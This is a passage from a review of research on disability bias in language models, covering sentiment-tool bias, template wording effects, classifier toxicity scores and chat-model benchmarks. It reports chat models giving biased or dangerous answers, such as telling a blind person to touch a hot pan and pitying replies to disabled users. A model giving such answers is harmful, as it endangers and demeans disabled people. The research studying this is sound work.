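Sentiment tools have disability biases of their own. In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023) inserted terms into otherwise identical sentences, such as "I have a ___ friend", and measured how the ratings changed. They compared clinical terms, such as "hearing loss", with terms common in social media, such as "deaf":

| Tool | Clinical terms | Social media terms | Terms for nondisabled people |
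|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 |

VADER's drop of 0.25 for clinical terms is four times the drop that the 2022 study attributed to BERT. If that study had not deleted the disability term first, it would mostly have measured VADER's bias. Deleting the term doesn't help if the model fills the blank with another disability word, and Hassan and colleagues list "deaf" and "disability" among the completions. When this happens, VADER's bias can make the language model look more biased than it is.

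Sentiment ratings can also miss contempt. Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, distinguished a sentence's tone from what they called regard, which is how the sentence makes readers think of the group. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has a negative tone but shows high regard for XYZ. Two popular sentiment tools gave a neutral rating to a sentence about someone who worked as a pimp. On 302 sentences, VADER's ratings correlated at 0.61 with human judgements of regard, and at only 0.54 when the sentences were about occupations. Sheng and colleagues conclude that studies relying on sentiment may underestimate bias. They covered gender, race and sexual orientation, but the same reasoning applies to disability. Sentiment ratings can also suggest contempt where there is none, as when "The deafblind man has died" gets a low rating without disparaging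 him.

Pity is the clearest case in which sentiment scores understate disability bias. Smith and colleagues give another example from BlenderBot 2.0, the chatbot that gave the pitying reply to an autistic father. It responded to a woman who was hard of hearing with "I'm sure you can still enjoy hiking", which is condescending despite its positive tone.

Newer models can take this much further. Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, asked GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to write social media posts as disabled people, and compared these with 1,250 Reddit posts by people who said they were disabled. VADER rated between 96% and 99.7% of the models' posts as positive, but 53% of the real posts as negative. The models used words like "grateful", "proud" and "journey" far more often, while the real posts more often mentioned jobs, doctors and pain.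 The real gap is probably smaller, because some people go to Reddit to complain and VADER gives clinical words lower scores. Still, these models would have done extremely well on a test that looked only for negative sentiment. Such a test would also have missed that career and entertainment came up disproportionately in posts written without any mention of disability.

One alternative is to label particular kinds of prejudice. *ABLEIST* (2025), which studies hiring scenarios written by chat models, has separate categories for infantilization and for assuming that all disabled people have the same needs. A language model given a few examples in the prompt identified infantilization with 83% accuracy, so the labels still contain many errors.

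### Changing a word in the template

A template that ends in "is ___" encourages words like "punished" and "banned", because English forms the passive with "is". Other templates would draw out other words. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, measured this for gender in RoBERTa, using the same kind of association score as Herold and colleagues. They calculated the percentage of traits that the model associated more with men:

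| Template | Positive traits | Negative traits |
|---|---|---|
| "is" | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "was" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "can be described as" | 6.1% | 2.7% |

Changing the tense alone reversed which gender the model appeared to favour. *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, another study from 2022, reached consistent conclusions with a wider set of models. But within each template, the figures for positive and negative traits differ by less than five points. The wording mainly changed how strongly the model associated men with traits of any kind. Comparing positive with negative traits in the same sentence, as Herold and colleagues did for disability, should therefore be safer than relying on the overall level of association.

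Restricting the answer to one token also excludes associations that take several words to express. BERT can complete "A blind person is ___" with "brave", but it can't put "an inspiration" or "a burden" in a single blank. Some of the best-known stereotypes about disabled people take this form, so one-word probes probably miss more of them than a written benchmark does. Lin and colleagues accept this kind of restriction because a finite set of answers is easier to analyse than free text.

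### Probe results and pair scores for the same model

The probes can help settle one disagreement among the pair metrics. Herold and colleagues tested the uncased base version of BERT, which Zalkikar and Chandra also used. Its AUL score for disability, 38.3, implies that it leans against stereotypes. But BERT associates disabled people less strongly with both warmth and competence, and the other BERT probes also found more negative words after most disability phrases. These results are hard to reconcile with the AUL score, so AUL probably understates this model's bias.

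The probes can't show whether BERT's CrowS-Pairs score of 61.7 or its CRR of 80.0 measures its bias more accurately. A drop of 0.06 in sentiment doesn't convert into a percentage of sentence pairs, so it is compatible with either score. To compare the two metrics, researchers would have to run the same probes on several models and check whether the models with more negative completions also have higher CRR or CrowS-Pairs scores. The five disability studies tested too few models for that, and their methods differ too much.

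The claim that benchmarks leave out associations the models have learned has better support. "Punished", "forbidden" and "died" have little in common with the beliefs about character and ability in most of the disability pairs examined earlier. Their absence lowers the disability score only if BERT would favour the disability sentence more often in the missing pairs than in the existing ones. Pairs such as "Deaf people are banned" and "Hearing people are banned" would test this directly, but they would measure how models describe the treatment of disabled people, which is a different bias from stereotyping.

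Research on chat models also suggests that fixed answers can hide bias. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, gave eight models descriptions of people with mental health conditions and asked multiple-choice questions, such as whether they would accept the person marrying into the family. They found substantially more stigma in the models' written reasoning than in the multiple-choice answers. One model was willing to accept a woman with symptoms of depression because her condition was treatable, which implies that it might reject someone with a chronic condition. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the reasoning is longer and so has more room for a stigmatizing remark.

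None of the five disability studies tested the general-purpose RoBERTa, on which the pair metrics nearly agree. Mina and colleagues tested only specialized models related to it. If the general-purpose model produced many negative words about disabled people that have no counterpart in CrowS-Pairs, the near agreement among the pair metrics would be much less reassuring.

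## Checking scores against classifiers and chat models

The general-purpose RoBERTa, which the five disability probes left out, also produces more negative words when a sentence mentions a stigmatized condition. Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) found this in tests of six pretrained models, reported in *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*. They also tested sentiment classifiers fine-tuned from models of this kind, so their study is relevant to whether a low disability score in a pretrained model means that products built on it will do little harm.

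### Ninety-three stigmatized conditions

Mei and colleagues took their 93 stigmatized conditions from a list that psychologists had compiled for the United States. The list includes deafness, blindness, autism, wheelchair use and schizophrenia, but also religions, tattoos and criminal records. For comparison, they chose 29 conditions without a stigma, such as being healthy, married or rich.

They based their sentences on the Social Distance Scale, a questionnaire about how willing people are to have someone as a tenant, colleague, neighbour or babysitter. One sentence was "It is ___ for me to rent a room to someone who has depression." For each sentence, they collected the model's 50 most probable words for the blank and rated each as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. Their ratings agreed closely (κ = 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

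The score is the negative words' share of the total probability, excluding irrelevant words. If negative words have a total probability of 0.30, positive words 0.15 and neutral words 0.05, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. The score gives more probable words more weight, unlike a count of the top ten words.

All six models had higher average scores for the stigmatized conditions than for the others. The gap was 0.28 for RoBERTa-large, 0.22 for RoBERTa-base and 0.10 for DistilBERT, with the other three models in between. Averaged across the models, 78 of the 93 stigmatized conditions scored above 0.5, compared with one of the other 29 ("skinny"). Disability and disease were among the high-scoring categories, and ethnicity scored lowest. The result for RoBERTa-base fits its scores on the CrowS-Pairs disability pairs, which were between 66.7 and 71.7 on every metric.

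The comparison is weaker for disability than for the list as a whole. The only unstigmatized condition in the disability category is "fertile", the only one for disease is "healthy", and mental illness has none. The 11 disabilities also include infertility and psoriasis. Sentences that named no condition mostly had lower scores than sentences that named one, even an unstigmatized one, so part of the effect may come from singling a person out.

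### From the model to the classifier

Mei and colleagues then gave four sentiment classifiers sentences such as "They are people who have depression." All four had rated "They are people" as neutral or positive, so a negative rating had to come from the added condition. More than half of the ratings were negative for 69 of the 93 stigmatized conditions, compared with three of the 29 non-stigmatized ones. All four classifiers rated the sentence about people who are completely deaf as negative.

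Across all 122 conditions, the pretrained models' scores correlated strongly with the share of negative ratings (r = 0.79). But these conditions range from being a sex offender or drug dealer to being rich or handsome. Any two reasonable measures of negativity would agree about those extremes, even if they disagreed about which disabilities a model treats worst. Mei and colleagues also averaged over models before calculating the correlation, and they acknowledge that it doesn't show bias passing from a particular model to its own classifier.

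Their published figures allow a rough check, because each classifier has a known parent among the six models. This table compares the gap between stigmatized and other conditions at both levels:

| Pretrained model | Gap in negative words | Classifier | Gap in negative ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.28 | SiEBERT | 0.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.22 | Twitter-RoBERTa | 0.58 |
| BERTweet-base | 0.20 | BERTweet sentiment | 0.51 |
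| DistilBERT | 0.10 | DistilBERT sentiment | 0.65 |

The model with the smallest gap has the classifier with the largest one, and vice versa. Four classifiers are too few to establish a negative relationship, and two of them have a neutral option, which makes their ratings hard to compare with the others. But the clearest reversal is between SiEBERT and the DistilBERT classifier, which both choose only between positive and negative. Their fine-tuning data could explain it, since SiEBERT learned from 14 datasets and the DistilBERT classifier from one.

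DistilBERT is an example of a model with a misleadingly low bias score. Its AUL score on the CrowS-Pairs disability pairs was 43.3, which suggests a slight preference against stereotypes. The sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT had 7.9 million downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as of January 2023. But it rates a plain statement that people are deaf as negative. That rating is harmless by itself, but it could do harm in a product that uses sentiment to rank job applications or moderate posts, two of the uses that Mei and colleagues mention.

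### Public sentiment and toxicity tools

In *Automated Ableism*, Venkit and colleagues tested public tools on real conversations as well as on the artificial sentences described earlier. They collected posts and comments from a Reddit forum about disability and tweets that used the words "disability" or "disabled". They then replaced those words with terms from four groups, which produced 4,201 sentences. Three of the six tools they tested are based on BERT or DistilBERT: a sentiment classifier and two versions of Toxic-BERT, which detects abusive comments. This table gives their average scores. Lower numbers are worse for sentiment, and higher numbers are worse for toxicity:

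| Tool | Clinical terms | Social media terms | Terms for nondisabled people | Ordinary adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (sentiment) | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Toxic-BERT, original | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Toxic-BERT, "unbiased" | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The conversations were the same in every column, so their subject can't explain the differences. Toxic-BERT could label a deaf person's post about being deaf as toxic because of one word. But each group had only five terms, and the social media terms included "mentally handicapped" and "physically handicapped", which many people find offensive. The averages don't show how much of the toxicity came from those two.

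The choice of sentences changed which version of Toxic-BERT looked better. In the conversations, the "unbiased" version gave social media terms about half the toxicity score that the original did. In the artificial sentences, the same terms raised its score by 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the original. A developer who tested only on the artificial sentences would have picked the original, which did worse on real posts.

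Some of the bias came from tools that don't use pretrained language models. TextBlob, a simple text-processing library, gave "My neighbour is a tall person" a score of 0 and "My neighbour is a blind person" a score of −0.50. VADER's earlier scores showed a similar bias. A product can combine a masked language model with tools like these, so even a perfect test of the model would miss part of the product's bias.

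### Does a model's score predict bias in applications?

Research on this question mostly concerns gender. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* tested whether raising or lowering the bias in word embeddings also changed the bias in systems built with them. Some of these systems worked out whom a pronoun referred to, and others detected hate speech. The paper covered gender and, in Spanish, migrants.

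The link was clearest for pronouns, where the embedding test and the application both dealt with women, men and careers. Even there, it appeared with one method of making embeddings but not with another, which builds words from smaller pieces. The study suggests that using these pieces makes the effects of a change harder to predict. BERT and RoBERTa also split words into pieces, but that doesn't show they would behave the same way.

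A later reanalysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), took the words for the embedding test from the application tests. With this closer match, the correlation was moderate to high for pronouns but still weak or absent for hate speech. Even when the embedding test gave a bias of zero, the pronoun system's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. According to the reanalysis, using the embedding test in place of the application test could therefore underestimate bias.

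Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, studied gender, race and religious bias in 19 newer models, including BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2. They measured how much each model's bias scores varied between groups, then checked whether models with more internal variation also had more variation in their outputs.

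They compared StereoSet, one of their intrinsic measures, with two classifiers' ratings of stereotypes in text that the models wrote. The correlations were −0.32 and −0.21 for gender and −0.18 and −0.08 for race, none of them statistically significant. When they compared only the racial groups that appeared in both tests, the correlations for race rose to 0.08 and 0.19.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with so few, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.43 to 0.69, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Matching the two measures more closely can also make a large difference. When Cao and colleagues changed another inside measure to use toxic words instead of unpleasant ones, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

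*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* adds that many measures of bias inside the model disagree with each other. Their results depend on the sentence template, the list of words and how researchers extract a word's representation from the model. The paper recommends testing fairness in applications instead, but notes that most of those tests are about gender, partly because gender datasets are easier to find. *Choose Your Lenses* also covers only gender, and found almost no correlation between the two kinds of test when they used different datasets.

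None of these studies checked whether a disability score predicts how an application treats disabled people. Mei and colleagues come closest, but they pooled disability with the other stigmas. The gender results suggest that a link is most likely when both tests concern the same belief. A score for whether a model associates mental illness with violence, for example, is probably a poor predictor of whether a hiring system marks down applicants who use wheelchairs.

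A direct test would score many encoders on disability pairs about work, fine-tune each one to assess job applications, and compare its assessments of applications that differ only in a mention of disability. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the bias scores and the differences in assessments with 80% power would take about 29 models. With only 60 pairs, noise in the bias scores would also make the correlation look weaker.

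### The same question with and without a disability

Tests of chat models measure the answers users receive, so they come closer to measuring harm in use. In *AccessEval*, Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025) asked 21 chat models 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, along with 2,106 versions that mentioned a type of disability, nine for each question. For example, they asked how to plan for an emergency fund, then asked the same question on behalf of a person with speech impairments. GPT-4o generated the questions, and the researchers removed unsuitable ones by hand.

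They scored the answers in three ways. VADER measured sentiment, a regard classifier measured how the answer portrayed people, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged relevance, completeness, accuracy and clarity on a ten-point scale. The table gives the percentage of disability questions whose answers scored at least 5% worse than the answer to the ordinary question, across all 21 models:

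| Disability | Worse regard | Worse sentiment | Worse quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 63 | 62 | 42 |
| Hearing | 61 | 67 | 42 |
| Vision | 61 | 52 | 37 |
| Learning | 59 | 49 | 37 |
| Speech | 56 | 60 | 48 |
| Genetic and developmental | 54 | 51 | 41 |
| Sensory and cognitive | 52 | 56 | 36 |
| Neurological | 51 | 55 | 43 |
| Mental health and behavioural | 47 | 44 | 37 |

Panda and colleagues describe the answers about hearing impairments as over 67% more negative, but that figure is the share of answers that scored worse, not the size of the drop. Even if mentioning a disability had no effect, up to about half of the answers could score worse through random variation. The two tone measures therefore give no sign of bias for mental health. To interpret the other figures, readers would also need to know how many answers scored better.

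Panda and colleagues tested the average scores and report significantly lower averages on all three measures for every model. Part of the drop in sentiment may come from VADER, which gives lower ratings to clinical terms that an answer about disability naturally repeats.

The drop in quality is harder to dismiss because some answers were plainly wrong. Models recommended captions to people with visual impairments and screen readers to people with hearing impairments. One suggested a nonexistent credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Such mistakes would directly affect a disabled person, even though they involve no stereotype about character or ability.

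The size of the typical drop is unclear. In a separate check on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of answers lost at least 5% of their quality score, but only 12% lost at least 20%. The main results give 45% for the same model at the 5% threshold, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Some of the drop may reflect harder questions, since general advice about saving money is easier to give than advice that accounts for a speech impairment.

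Three human raters scored 1,200 answers from two of the models, and the judge's scores correlated well with theirs (0.84). Panda and colleagues don't say whether any of the raters were disabled. Larger models tended to make fewer factual errors, but their tone was no better. The 21 models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may make fewer mistakes.

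### Harms that moderation tools miss

In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) worked with disabled people to decide what counted as harm. More than 100 took part in five workshops, and disabled contributors could veto any category they didn't recognize as meaningful. The resulting 12 categories include stereotyping, pity, physically dangerous advice, discouraging people from asserting their rights, and reinforcing harmful patterns of thought.

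The team wrote 175 prompts, 81 of them ordinary questions and 94 designed to provoke a bad answer. They gave each prompt to Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4, which produced 525 responses in total. In one response, a model told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In another, a model answered a request from someone afraid to leave the house by giving them a full list of what could go wrong outside.

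Two of four raters, all with experience of disability, judged each response. They disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses, and a fifth person decided those cases. In the final count, 23.6% of responses were judged harmful (32.0% for Llama, 22.9% for Grok and 16.0% for Phi). Where both raters had agreed, 13.9% of the answers to ordinary questions were judged harmful.

Kim and colleagues also ran OpenAI's moderation system and a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier on the responses. The tools flagged only 1% and 2% of the harmful responses, or no more than about three each. Both missed every harmful response outside the stereotyping category.

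Kim and colleagues conclude that standard safety evaluation catches overt failures but misses subtle ones. The claim about subtle failures has good support, at least for these two tools, which is unsurprising because a hate-speech classifier isn't designed to recognize bad cooking advice. The claim about overt failures has weaker support. They say that general safety training already catches deliberate attempts to provoke stereotypes, but 52% of those prompts produced a harmful response, and stereotyping was the most common harm overall.

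The harm rates depend heavily on the raters. Their agreement on whether a response was harmful was low on average (κ = 0.31) and close to chance for pity (κ = 0.09). Kim and colleagues attribute this to real disagreement among disabled people about what is harmful, since the raters agreed much more on physical danger and stereotyping. The fifth person, who settled disputes, had experience of testing AI systems but not of disability, and noticed fewer of the subtle harms. The final rate might have been higher if a disabled person had settled them instead.

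The raters' disabilities related to mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. Nobody on the research team had direct experience of being Deaf or hard of hearing, yet responses about hearing and speech had a harm rate of 30.0%. The authors, who also served as raters, worked at Microsoft, whose Phi-4 model had the lowest harm rate. The raters couldn't see which model had written each response, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

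### Cheerful posts that still differ

Comparing sentiment alone can miss differences in word choice. Bombieri and colleagues had three chat models each write 360 posts as disabled people and 360 as people with no stated disability. The posts written as disabled people were far more cheerful than those by disabled Reddit users, and VADER rated almost all the models' posts in both sets as positive.

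When writing posts as disabled people, all three models used significantly more words linked to sadness and fewer linked to joy than in their other posts. Among the emotional words that most distinguished the two sets, 39% of those typical of the disability posts had negative associations, compared with 21% of those typical of the other posts. The disability posts also tended to follow a set story, in which someone faces a challenge, grows and reaches acceptance, while the other posts mostly described an ordinary day.

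GPT-4o-mini was cheerful even when writing posts as a person with depression. An automatic detector found no signs of depression in any of its disability posts, but moderate or severe signs in 47% of the Reddit posts. A model that can't portray depression convincingly could mislead anyone who uses it to simulate patients or survey respondents.

The evidence that the models associate careers with nondisabled people is less clear. One of the six instructions for the disability posts asked about experiences of disability, which left less room for other subjects. The career words also included "status", which appeared in an instruction for the general posts. "Career", "profession" and "productivity" are better evidence. No disabled people rated the posts, so the study doesn't show how disabled readers would react to the difference in content.

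### What carries over to masked language models

Most of the chat models' faults aren't evidence of how biased BERT or RoBERTa is. Chat models write whole answers, and developers train them further to make those answers helpful and inoffensive. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that this extra training causes the excessive cheerfulness, though they didn't test the idea. BERT has had no such training, and it completed sentences about disabled people with words like "punished" and "died". The chat models' wrong advice about screen readers also has no direct equivalent in masked language models, which don't give advice.

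The results for classifiers are more relevant, because filtering text is still one of the main uses of encoders. Toxic-BERT gave higher toxicity scores to conversations that mentioned deaf or autistic people, while the RoBERTa-based classifier missed nearly all the responses that disabled raters considered harmful. A filter with both faults could remove posts by disabled people and let through text that patronizes them. If a developer used it to prepare training data, the next model would learn from the text it kept.

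A sentence-pair score doesn't measure either fault, because a filter's errors also depend on its labelled examples and on the threshold for removing a post. Two filters built on the same RoBERTa model could treat disabled people very differently, even though that model has only one disability score on any given metric.
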